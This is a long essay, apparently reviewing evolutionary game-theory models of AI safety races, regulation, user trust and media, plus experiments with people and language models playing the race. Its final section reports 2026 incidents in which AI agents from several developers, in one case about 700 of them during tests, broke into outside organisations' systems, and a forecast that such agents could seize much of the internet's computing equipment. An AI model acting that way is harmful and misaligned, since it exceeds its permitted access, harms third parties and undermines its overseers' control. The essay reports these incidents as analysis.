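The vigilant incentive also has a weakness, shown in the first column of the table. Under a high-quality regulator, Always Safe and Safe if watched behave identically, so developers can drift from one to the other. Once all developers are Always Safe, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so regulators switch to low quality and Unsafe play returns. Bova and colleagues give this as one reason why many, but not all, regulators in the dilemma zone invest in quality.

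The size of the difference between the schemes depends on how strongly regulators respond to small differences in payoff. Suppose developers copy each other with β = 0.02, the paper's value, and regulators with β = 1. In a calculation from the published payoffs, developers then play Safe about 61 per cent of the time under the vigilant incentive and almost never under the bounty, which fits the paper's description. If regulators also copy with β = 0.02, the figures are about 46 and 31 per cent, because a gain of 0.2 then has little effect on regulators' choices and many invest or stop investing by chance.

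So the rule is right under both schemes in the dilemma zone. The bounty fails because once developers behave, nobody pays the regulator to keep monitoring them.

### When should a regulator give up?

In this model, a more effective regulator is not always better. With s = 1.5 and only the prize counted, Safe play prevails when the probability of a setback is above 0.78 if regulators detect no Unsafe play, above 0.65 if they detect it 30 per cent of the time, and above 0.35 at 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, it prevails even when there is no risk. Developers as a group are better off playing Safe only above 0.33, so a detection rate of about 60 per cent nearly removes the dilemma zone without suppressing much Unsafe play that benefits them. Under the published payoffs, the same holds for any speed advantage s, because at that rate Safe play prevails above 1 − 0.97/s, almost exactly the welfare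 threshold of 1 − 1/s. Bova and colleagues also find that a rate of around 0.6 works best.

They then compare the market with a government that inspects developers itself and always does so at high quality. Unlike the market, the government deters Unsafe play throughout the dilemma zone. But it also punishes Unsafe developers in the innovation zone. At a setback probability of 0.1, two Unsafe developers earn 67.5 each if nobody inspects them and 43.2 under a high-quality regulator. They stay Unsafe either way, so inspection cuts their payoffs by more than a third without making them Safe.

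In this situation, a private regulator on a vigilant incentive would stop investing. It can't deter the developers and will often fail to catch both, so it expects to earn −0.57 by investing and 0 by not investing. Bova and colleagues see this as an advantage of the market under uncertainty, because regulators withdraw in the innovation zone, where the rule is wrong, without anyone having to know that it is wrong. This works only if the payment is modest. Above about 2.8, high quality is profitable even when every developer is Unsafe, and private regulators over-regulate just as the government does.

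However, regulators withdraw because they can't deter developers, so their withdrawal doesn't show that the public is safe. Suppose, as the paper does in its illustration, that large language models have a setback probability of around 0.5 and that skipping safety makes development about four times faster. The developers' threshold is then 0.75, so a regulatory market would mainly over-regulate. But if a setback also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the threshold would fall below 0.5, and the same risk would call for regulation. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough, and that governments can then justify higher payments and more detection. In one example, the market already does much more good when the harm is a fifth of society's benefit from having the technology early.

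The government also has to learn what its regulators missed, or it can't take the money back. If it discovered only half of the misses, a low-quality regulator would keep half its payment on average, and g would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. Bova and colleagues accept that a regulatory market therefore also needs a capable public inspector. They also warn that developers may pay more to regulators who judge them leniently, but the model leaves out such collusion. If the prize is as large as in a short race, a developer could easily outbid a government payment of 1.2.

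### Users who can stay away

Users can also reward good regulators. *Trust AI Regulation?* models encounters between one user, one developer and one regulator, each drawn from a separate population. The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it, or stays away. The developer plays Safe or Unsafe, and the regulator either enforces the rules or saves the expense of doing so. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt.

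The next table uses the paper's main values. Adoption gives the developer and the regulator 4 each, and a safe product gives the user 4. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. When an enforcing regulator punishes an Unsafe developer, the developer loses 1.5 and the regulator loses another 0.5. The harm to the user from an unsafe product varies in the paper and is 0.4 here.

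| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | doesn't enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, a Safe developer and an enforcing regulator each lose 0.5, and everyone else gets nothing.

A regulator earns more by not enforcing the rules, whatever the other players do. Regulators copy their more successful peers, so they stop enforcing, developers stop spending on safety, and users stop adopting the products. Raising the fine doesn't change this, because no regulator imposes it. If even an unsafe product were slightly useful, users would adopt it despite the danger.

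The rule makes sense in this model because a safe product costs only 0.5 more to make and is worth 4.4 more to its user. Unless an unsafe product is nearly as good as a safe one, the model has no innovation zone, so it can't show whether a rule would over-regulate. Regulation fails here because enforcement costs money and brings in no revenue.

Suppose the government now rewards regulators for catching Unsafe developers. If the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5 and every user adopts, regulators gain by enforcing as long as more than a third of developers are Unsafe, and developers gain by being Safe as long as more than a third of regulators enforce. When Unsafe play is widespread, regulators start enforcing and developers become Safe. Regulators then have nobody to catch and stop enforcing, so Unsafe play spreads again. Like the bounty in the regulatory market, this reward gives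 regulators no reason to keep enforcing once developers are Safe.

Users may tolerate this cycle because, with very large populations, two thirds of developers are Safe on average. Users therefore gain overall if the harm from an unsafe product is less than twice the benefit of a safe one. Some starting points still lead to nobody adopting. In the finite-population version, where new strategies are rare, trust never develops if an unsafe product does its users any harm. In that version, developers are all Safe or all Unsafe at any one time. When all are Unsafe, users leave, and regulators no longer earn rewards for catching anyone.

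### Users who check the regulator

The paper calls its other remedy conditional trust. Users learn whether a regulator enforces the rules and adopt only if it does, so a regulator that stops enforcing loses its funding. When every developer is Safe and every user is discerning, the regulator earns 3.5 by enforcing and nothing otherwise, which gives it a reason to keep enforcing even though no developer is breaking the rules.

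Trust, enforcement and safety can then sustain one another, provided that the fine exceeds the cost of safety (1.5 against 0.5 here) and a regulator's funding from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement (4 against 0.5). In the finite-population results, low enforcement costs lead to this outcome whether or not unsafe products harm their users, and whatever the reward for catching unsafe developers.

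If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, it exceeds the regulator's funding, and conditional trust is no longer enough. A reward above 1.5 for catching Unsafe developers makes enforcement worthwhile when such developers are common, but regulators stop enforcing once developers become Safe. If unsafe products are harmful, neither safety nor adoption develops in the finite-population results. If unsafe products are slightly useful, conditional trust reduces adoption because users turn down products they would otherwise have accepted. Here too, regulation fails because nobody covers its cost. The paper recommends that governments build their own capacity to assess AI systems, subsidise organisations that assess them well, and publish enough information about regulators for users to tell them apart.

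In the paper's model, users either trust conditionally or stay away. Real users can also adopt without checking. If developers are Safe and some users do so, a regulator that stops enforcing loses only the users who check. With the values above, the prospect of losing them is enough to keep the regulator enforcing as long as they make up more than one user in eight.

However, nothing in the payoffs keeps that share above one in eight. When all regulators enforce, a user who never checks does as well as one who does, and better if checking takes any effort. Blind trust can therefore spread until regulators can safely stop enforcing. Ordinary Safe developers replace punishers for the same reason. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies the spread of blind trust in a model where trust means monitoring a partner less often, and where users and developers adapt to each other over repeated encounters.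 If users trust fully, developers can shift growing risks onto them. The paper concludes that easy monitoring matters and that users should never stop checking altogether.

### Who pays the investigators?

Few users can judge a developer or a regulator for themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* adds a fourth population, commentators, who include journalists and other opinion leaders. Users either follow a commentator's recommendation or never adopt. A commentator can either guess or pay for an investigation, which always gives the right answer.

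The paper compares commentators who investigate developers with commentators who investigate regulators. If reports on developers are accurate, users avoid unsafe products, and an Unsafe developer sells nothing. Developers then become Safe, and regulators stop enforcing because enforcement is no longer needed. Under the published payoffs, a developer gains by being Safe as long as more than one commentator in eight investigates. This assumes that all users follow recommendations, commentators who don't investigate guess correctly half the time, and regulators do nothing.

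Accurate reports on regulators bring back conditional trust, with the same limits. Regulators enforce if adoption covers their costs, so both investigation and enforcement need funding. Reporting on developers is therefore better where enforcement is expensive, if commentators can find out what developers do. That may be no easier for a journalist than for an inspector with legal powers.

Commentators follow incentives as well. A correct recommendation improves their reputation by b_I and a wrong one damages it by c_w. An investigation costs c_I, and a guess is wrong with probability p_w. If all users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

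p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

With p_w at one half and c_w at 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if a correct report brings any reputational gain. If it costs 5, the gain has to exceed 9, more than twice what a safe product is worth to its user. Below that, commentators guess instead of investigating, and unsafe development increases. This can happen even with a sound rule and a regulator able to enforce it, because investigation is underfunded.

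The condition probably understates the problem, because p_w stays fixed as developers change. If nearly every product were safe, a commentator who called everything safe would nearly always be right. The more investigation had helped to make products safe, the less incentive commentators would have to keep investigating.

### Safety without a regulator

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator and lets users decide whether to pay for information. One of its examples is a Google search feature that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in 2024. The story spread through social media and then traditional media, and Google adjusted the feature.

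Users in this model can always adopt, never adopt, follow a free source that gives random advice, or pay 0.1 for a good source, which is right 90 per cent of the time in the main example. A user gains 0.4 from adopting a safe product and loses 0.8 from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays 0.1 for safety.

If the remaining users adopt blindly, developers do better to be Safe once about 31 per cent of users read the good source. But when more than about 82 per cent of developers are Safe, readers do better to cancel the subscription and adopt everything. This creates another cycle, in which good information makes products safe, users stop paying for the information, developers exploit them, and users start paying again.

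The cycle can also fail to start. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6 per cent ended in collapse, with every developer Unsafe and no user adopting. In one example, where safety cost more and information cost less, a lasting cycle emerged if half the developers were Safe at the start, but collapse followed if 45 per cent were. In simulations with finite populations, where players sometimes try new strategies at random, the population could escape collapse.

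Safety also broke down when the good source was too inaccurate, or when either information or safety cost too much. With the other values as above, the cost limits were roughly 0.35 for information and 0.25 for safety. Since this model has no rule that could be wrong, the failure lies in how information is funded. Each reader pays for it, while blind adopters benefit from the resulting safer products.

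### Harm that users don't feel

In all these models, users respond only to harm that reaches them. A patient may stop using a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, but a satisfied customer has no such reason to abandon a product that hurts somebody else. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues exclude harms to people other than the user from their model, giving copyright violations, biased decisions and political polarisation as examples. For these harms, discerning users can't replace a regulator, and a regulator whose funding depends on adoption has little reason to act.

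The models with users also leave out the race. *Trust AI Regulation?* acknowledges that it doesn't fully capture competition between AI companies. In its model, developers depend on current sales, so losing users is a serious punishment. In a short race, where the prize far outweighs current sales, a developer could lose every customer along the way and still gain overall if that helped it finish first. User pressure would work in such a race only if customers also decided who got the prize, for example by refusing to buy the winning system.

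Bova and colleagues include the race and regulators but not users, so none of these models combines all three. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists the questions that such a combination would have to answer: when users' trust slows a risky race, when it speeds one up, and how public scandals change what developers do. It also points out that most existing models assume a single winner, whereas open and proprietary systems may continue to coexist and serve different customers. In such a market, developers would depend on their users for longer, and users' threat to leave would influence them more.

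## Do people and language models play the race as predicted?

The models' predictions about developers follow from assumed payoffs and an assumed rule for how developers copy each other. There was little direct evidence of how anyone behaves in such a race until July 2026, when Fernández Domingos and Han published an experiment in which people played the race game for money. They and others then had language models play the same game.

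### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research studies, and paired them. Each participant ran a company in a race for technological supremacy and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Speeds and round payoffs were the same as in the baseline race, so Unsafe moved the company one and a half steps instead of one and always earned more than Safe within the round.

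The race ended at random rather than at a finishing line. It lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead when the race ended won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and two participants who were level split it.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, playing Unsafe in half the rounds meant a 30 per cent risk. Participants saw their current risk on screen, along with both players' progress and last moves. Anyone who finished second kept their round payoffs and faced no risk.

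In this race, Unsafe play helps a participant win but doesn't bring the prize any sooner. The next table gives the average total earnings.

| Maximum setback risk | Each earns if both always play Safe | Each earns if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 |

The pair does better with all-Safe play when the maximum risk is above about 13 per cent. If the only strategies were Always Safe and Always Unsafe, Safe would risk-dominate Unsafe above about 66 per cent. The baseline short race has nearly the same thresholds, zero and two thirds, if one counts the total prize instead of the prize per round. The upper threshold lies between 60 and 90 per cent, so the theory gives good reason to expect much more Safe play at 90 per cent than at 60.

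### The preregistered results

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses and planned analysis in May 2024, before collecting data. Preregistration stops researchers from presenting a pattern they happened to find as one they had predicted.

The researchers predicted more Safe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but participants played Unsafe about as often at both. From the second round on, they chose it 55.8 per cent of the time at the lower risk and 56.4 per cent at the higher. The experiment could have detected a large effect but not a slight one. A rough calculation from the published effect size gives a 95 per cent range from about 5 points less Unsafe play at the higher risk to about 7 points more. At the 90 per cent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe as often as the average participant had about an even chance of losing everything.

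The other preregistered question was whether people who are more willing to take risks play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how often they played Unsafe, and the relationship was no stronger when the maximum risk was high.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the first data. Participants in it played Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time, which is significantly more than at either of the higher risks in a simple comparison over all rounds. But the groups took part in different months and differed in other ways. South Africans, for example, made up 69 per cent of the participants at 10 per cent risk, 23 per cent at 60 and 43 per cent at 90. The simple comparison also treats the two members of a pair as independent, although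 they react to each other. In a regression that accounts for this dependence and for age, sex, nationality and risk attitude, the difference is no longer significant.

### What people responded to

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Patterns found this way need to be confirmed with new data, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance.

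A logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, all from the second round or later, estimated how much each factor changes the odds of Unsafe play. The clearest result is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficient for the rival's Unsafe move is about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. For a participant who had just played Safe, this would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 per cent.

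The size of this effect depends on the method. The preregistered regression gives each pair its own baseline, so that two people who both play Unsafe often aren't mistaken for copying each other. With this adjustment, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled early into one kind of play. The strongest predictor in that regression is the participant's own last move, and people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to do so again.

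According to the paper's title, falling behind drives Unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for following a rival. The paper's charts show more Unsafe play among participants who were behind. In the fullest regression, being one step behind multiplies the odds of Unsafe play by about 1.3 (p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both participants played Safe. According to the published coefficients, the effect nearly disappears if only the rival had just played Unsafe. If the participant had just played Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Participants who were ahead were also more likely to play Unsafe in simpler regressions that give position the same effect in every situation.

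A player's position in the race is hard to interpret because it depends on past choices. People who often play Unsafe get ahead, so leaders include many who would play Unsafe in any position. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Earlier tournament experiments, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, give some independent support for such a tendency. Participants often took greater risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the reward.

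People who began with Unsafe also tended to play it more later, although this is only marginally significant in the fullest regression. All these factors together explain a small part of the variation in choices. Fernández Domingos and Han add that the results are associations and don't show that one move causes the next.

### A strategy that starts Unsafe

Many participants in the first wave of the experiment played Unsafe in the first round and then responded to their rivals. None of the three baseline strategies does this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe (or more simply, "Unsafe-first"), which starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

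Against Always Safe, Unsafe-first gains half a step in the first round, then plays Safe and keeps its lead until the end. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, its setback risk is 10 per cent, because it plays Unsafe in one round out of nine. It earns about 99 on average, while two Always Safe players would earn 59 each. Once Unsafe-first is available, Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risks in the experiment.

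The result is less one-sided when Unsafe-first plays against Conditionally Safe. Each copies the other's last move, so they take turns playing Unsafe. Unsafe-first wins if the race ends after an odd number of rounds and ties if it ends after an even number.

At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, Conditionally Safe earns 16.6 over nine rounds against Always Unsafe, whereas a second Always Unsafe player would earn 6.8 against the same opponent. It lacks this advantage at lower risks. Conditionally Safe does better because it falls half a step behind in the first round and loses the prize, and only winners can have setbacks. If it had to bear the risk of its own Unsafe rounds, it would earn about 3.3. The advantage also depends on round income, since a player in this game can earn about a sixth of the prize while finishing second. In the baseline short race, round income is tiny beside the prize,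 so reciprocity does not help.

Fernández Domingos and Han put all four strategies into an evolutionary model with 100 players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predictions for strong selection (β = 2) and a 2 per cent chance that a player changes strategy at random.

| Maximum setback risk | Strategy that prevails | Predicted Unsafe play | Unsafe play by participants |
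|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Unsafe-first | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Conditionally Safe | 1.9% | 56.4% |

### Do the data support the model?

Under strong selection, the model is wrong about both how much behaviour changes and where. It predicts almost the same behaviour at 10 and 60 per cent, then a collapse of Unsafe play between 60 and 90. Participants played Unsafe somewhat less at 60 per cent than at 10, and no less at 90 than at 60.

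Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer fit by lowering β to 0.01 and raising the chance of random change to 5 per cent. They interpret these values as a sign of the noise expected in human behaviour, and report that the model still reproduces the broad pattern across the three treatments.

This is weak support for the model. If β is zero, payoffs have no influence on who copies whom, and the model must predict exactly 50 per cent Unsafe play at every level of risk. This is because the four strategies form mirror-image pairs, in which swapping Safe and Unsafe turns Always Safe into Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe into Unsafe-first. The participants' averages, between 56 and 64 per cent, are close to 50. Making selection weaker and random change more frequent moves the predictions towards 50 per cent, so it can improve the fit even if the model is wrong about how payoffs affect behaviour.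 The fit also uses only three medians, one for each treatment, and a strategy that the researchers added after seeing some of the data.

The 10 per cent treatment is a better test. Fernández Domingos and Han added it because their revised model predicted clearer differences at low risk, and Unsafe play was indeed more common in that treatment. But a simpler theory, in which people are a little more careful when they have more to lose, would predict the same. A more demanding test would estimate β from one experiment and use it to predict the results of another.

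The experiment also leaves out imitation, which is central to the evolutionary models. Each participant played one race and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could copy a more successful player. The model's predictions are for a population whose members have been copying one another for a very long time. People playing for the first time may behave differently, so their behaviour can neither confirm nor refute the model.

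The experiment does challenge the use of the model to forecast a first race. When the maximum risk rose from 10 to 60 per cent, Unsafe play fell modestly at most, and the next increase had no visible effect. If developers reacted in the same way, a more dangerous technology would not make them careful until they had seen the consequences.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game: GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, three Gemini Flash models from Google, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against a copy of itself. In every round, the prompt described the state of the race and the previous moves, the model returned an action, and a separate program calculated the result.

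People played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time over the first five rounds. The average was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Pham and colleagues also give the percentages over whole races for five of the models, with 20 players at each level of risk.

| Maximum setback risk | People (from round two) | Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
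|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 70.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

None of the five models reproduces the predicted collapse between 60 and 90 per cent. The Gemini models play steadily more safely as the risk rises, while the two OpenAI models hardly change their play.

Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. It played Unsafe 33 per cent of the time on average, which suggests that it also nearly always played Safe at 60 per cent. If so, it played whatever earned the pair most at each level of risk, which neither the participants nor the evolutionary model did. But its rival was a copy of itself that made the same choices, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a rival that kept playing Unsafe.

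GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average but behaved very differently, because it hardly reacted to its rival. Pham and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each group's decisions to see what best predicted the next move. The rival's last move made up 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano.

The weight on a rival's last move does not necessarily measure reciprocity. For Claude Opus 5 that weight is 43 per cent, but both copies switched from Unsafe to Safe as the risk rose, so a rival's last move mainly indicated which risk applied.

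People also differed more from one another than the copies of most models did. A clustering program sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among people. All of Claude Opus 5's sequences fell into two patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Replacing people with many copies of one such model in an experiment would therefore lose most of the variety, even if their average behaviour matched.

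### Does a model understand the game?

A model can return a valid move without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues therefore tested comprehension, but only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round, but it worked out the next state of the race correctly in only 22 per cent of cases and the expected payoff in 17 per cent.

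Someone who tested only this model's knowledge of the rules would have concluded that it could play the game. The result is weak evidence about the seven other models, some of which are probably much more capable. Their comprehension is unknown, so a low rate of Unsafe play could reflect caution, a correct calculation or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

Qwen's choices also shifted when the presentation changed but the rules did not. With a card listing the consequences of each possible pair of moves, its Unsafe play went from 52 to 61 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Only 3 per cent of first-round choices changed, and the rest of the difference built up in later rounds.

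In another test, Pham and colleagues presented the game through eight stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. When P meant Safe, choices in six of the stories differed from those in an abstract version of the game by up to 34 percentage points, but the story made no difference when Q meant Safe. In the technology story, Qwen never played Unsafe at any level of risk, while in others it played Unsafe up to a third of the time.

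Pham and colleagues did not fully balance how they assigned the letters, and Qwen failed the comprehension test for this version. They therefore treat the differences as reactions to the prompt rather than informed strategy. They did not repeat the wording test with the other models, so nobody knows how far those models' results depend on phrasing.

Instructions about attitude to risk had a much larger effect. The researchers told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes, from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to gamble had almost no relation to Unsafe play. The two measures are not equivalent, since the models were instructed to have an attitude and people brought their own.

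### Races with three to five models

The theory predicts more Unsafe play with more competitors. Pham and colleagues ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Players in the race | Unsafe play by GPT-5.4-nano | Unsafe play by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 83.7% | 16.2% |
| Four | 87.0% | 26.8% |
| Five | 84.0% | 21.9% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was much higher in these races than in the two-player race, but it is uncertain whether competition caused the difference, as predicted. These races also had different round payoffs and longer prompts, and the researchers ran no two-player races under matching conditions.

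Without instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe about 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. This resembles the claim about people who fall behind. When the prompt described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, and the model played Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that players who choose Unsafe more often are more likely to be in the lead, a problem that also complicates the human data. GPT-5.4-nano's choices depended mostly on the instructions and hardly at all on its position.

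### Language models as users and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had two language models play the game between a user, a developer and a regulator, which does not include a race. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Both date from 2024 and are old by late-2026 standards. In each game, the same model played all three roles, and the players did not communicate.

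In the evolutionary version, conditional trust sustains safety only if enforcement is cheap. In single-round games, GPT-4o behaved as predicted when enforcement was cheap, with conditional trust leading to more adoption, enforcement and safe development. But conditional trust had the same effect when enforcement was expensive, where the theory predicts that trust collapses.

Mistral Large did the reverse, tending towards trust and safety when users could adopt without conditions. Under conditional trust, users stayed away, developers ignored the rules and regulators did not enforce them, whether enforcement was cheap or expensive. The theory therefore correctly predicted GPT-4o's behaviour when enforcement was cheap and Mistral Large's when it was expensive.

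The language models also behaved differently from each other when the same three players met for ten rounds. With GPT-4o, developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs and attitudes from their training data, such as distrust of institutions. They also compare choosing a language model to choosing a sample of people, since a different choice can change the result.

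### From players to companies

The human experiment is more useful as evidence about a mechanism than as a forecast of what companies will do. Its participants had no shareholders or safety staff, and their own earnings were their only reason to take precautions. Many still tended to choose Unsafe after a rival did. If this tendency is confirmed, it is a reason to take conditional strategies seriously in models of companies, which can also observe and respond to one another.

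Companies could behave more safely or less safely than the participants did, because the experiment differed from a real race in several ways. Participants knew the exact risk of a setback, whereas developers have to estimate it and may underestimate it. A setback cost a participant a few pounds and hurt nobody else, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when an accident would harm the public. Participants also saw every move their rival made, but a company often can't tell whether a competitor has skipped a test and may act on suspicion.

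Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to reduce the pressure to match Unsafe rivals. Their results suggest that transparency alone could encourage shortcuts as well as precautions, if companies copy what they see their rivals do.

Language models are a poor substitute for developers in such experiments. If one sentence about an executive's character can change the rate of Unsafe play by more than 50 percentage points, the person who writes the prompt largely decides the outcome. The tests are more informative about AI agents that might make such choices themselves. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that developers and other private organisations might use agents to help draft governance guidelines. Such an agent's instructions could affect its choices more than the level of danger does, so an organisation would need to test the exact model and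 wording it intended to use.

None of the three studies tests whether regulation can make developers worse off. The human experiment would need a different design to do so, because Unsafe play doesn't shorten its races. Even if there were no risk, two participants who always played Unsafe would earn 68 each, only 9 more than two who always played Safe. A proper test would let participants who play Unsafe finish sooner and start another race in the time saved. It would also let participants see which strategies had earned the most, and penalize Unsafe play in some groups but not others.

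## Which of the models' assumptions fit the AI industry of 2026?

Han and colleagues chose their values for speed, risk and the prize instead of measuring them, so events in the industry can't confirm or refute the models' thresholds. Those events can still show which assumptions are plausible and whether more realistic ones would make the dilemma zone larger or smaller.

### Does the winner take all?

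If being first brought lasting supremacy, the company with the best model should stay ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks.

These figures overstate how often companies overtake one another, because they include changes between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place to its o1, and the two together led for 194 days. OpenAI's GPT-5 later lost first place to GPT-5 Pro by half a point. The figures also include changes of leader based on any difference in score, however small. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

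Followers are close behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Customers can therefore usually get something close to the leader's product from another supplier within a year, whereas the runner-up in the baseline race gets none of the prize.

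In the model, sharing the prize lets Safe play prevail at much lower setback probabilities. If the winner of a short race gets two thirds of the prize, and the runner-up gets one third when it finishes its own product, the threshold for Safe play falls from 0.78 to 0.52 at s = 1.5. All-Safe is still better for the developers above 0.33, so the dilemma zone shrinks by more than half, and it disappears if the two shares are equal.

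But these data are about successive products and may not apply to a final prize. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A company that could use its own models to pull away from its rivals might keep its lead for much longer than seven weeks. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* takes a middle position, describing AI development as often ["winner-takes-most"].

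The evidence suggests that the dilemma is less likely for ordinary generations of models than in the baseline race. The winner may still take the whole prize in a race to build AI that improves itself without human help. Measuring welfare per round would also suit that race poorly, because its prize could be won only once.

### Who pays for a setback?

In the baseline race, a setback destroys everything the Unsafe developer has gained and harms nobody else. The best-documented accident of 2026 differed in both respects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during internal security tests, the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and obtained limited private data. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or how its products worked. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked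 Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes a review by the research institute METR, which found that about 700 AI agents took part.

OpenAI suffered losses, but it did not lose everything. Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued the computing time for OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, though some or all of this may have come out of the existing research budget. OpenAI also paused the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

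Other companies' accidents followed the same pattern. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases in which models from Anthropic and Google each hacked three outside organisations and a model from Meta hacked one.

Developers have less incentive to be careful if a setback takes only part of their gains. In the short race with s = 1.5, Safe play prevails only if the probability of a setback, multiplied by the fraction of gains the developer loses, is above 0.78. If the developer loses half its gains, Safe play doesn't prevail even when a setback is certain, so the compliance zone disappears.

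The effect of a half loss depends on the harm to outsiders. If only developers' payoffs count, a half loss raises the level of risk above which all-Safe is better from 0.33 to 0.67, which enlarges the innovation zone. If outsiders also lose as much as the prize is worth, that level falls to 0.13, and nearly the whole range of risk becomes a dilemma zone.

The harm in July was far smaller. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that in six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast by the head of a competing company, and the incidents so far don't show how likely it is. Still, they are evidence that outsiders can be harmed while the developer stays in the race, which makes a dilemma more likely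 wherever the possible harm is large.

The model treats detection as a fixed chance in each round. In the same cases, discovery depended on victims, journalists and the developers themselves, and could take months. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. After an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed in September what its model had done in May. Anthropic found its cases by searching through 141,000 test runs, a search that Forlini links to the news about Hugging Face.

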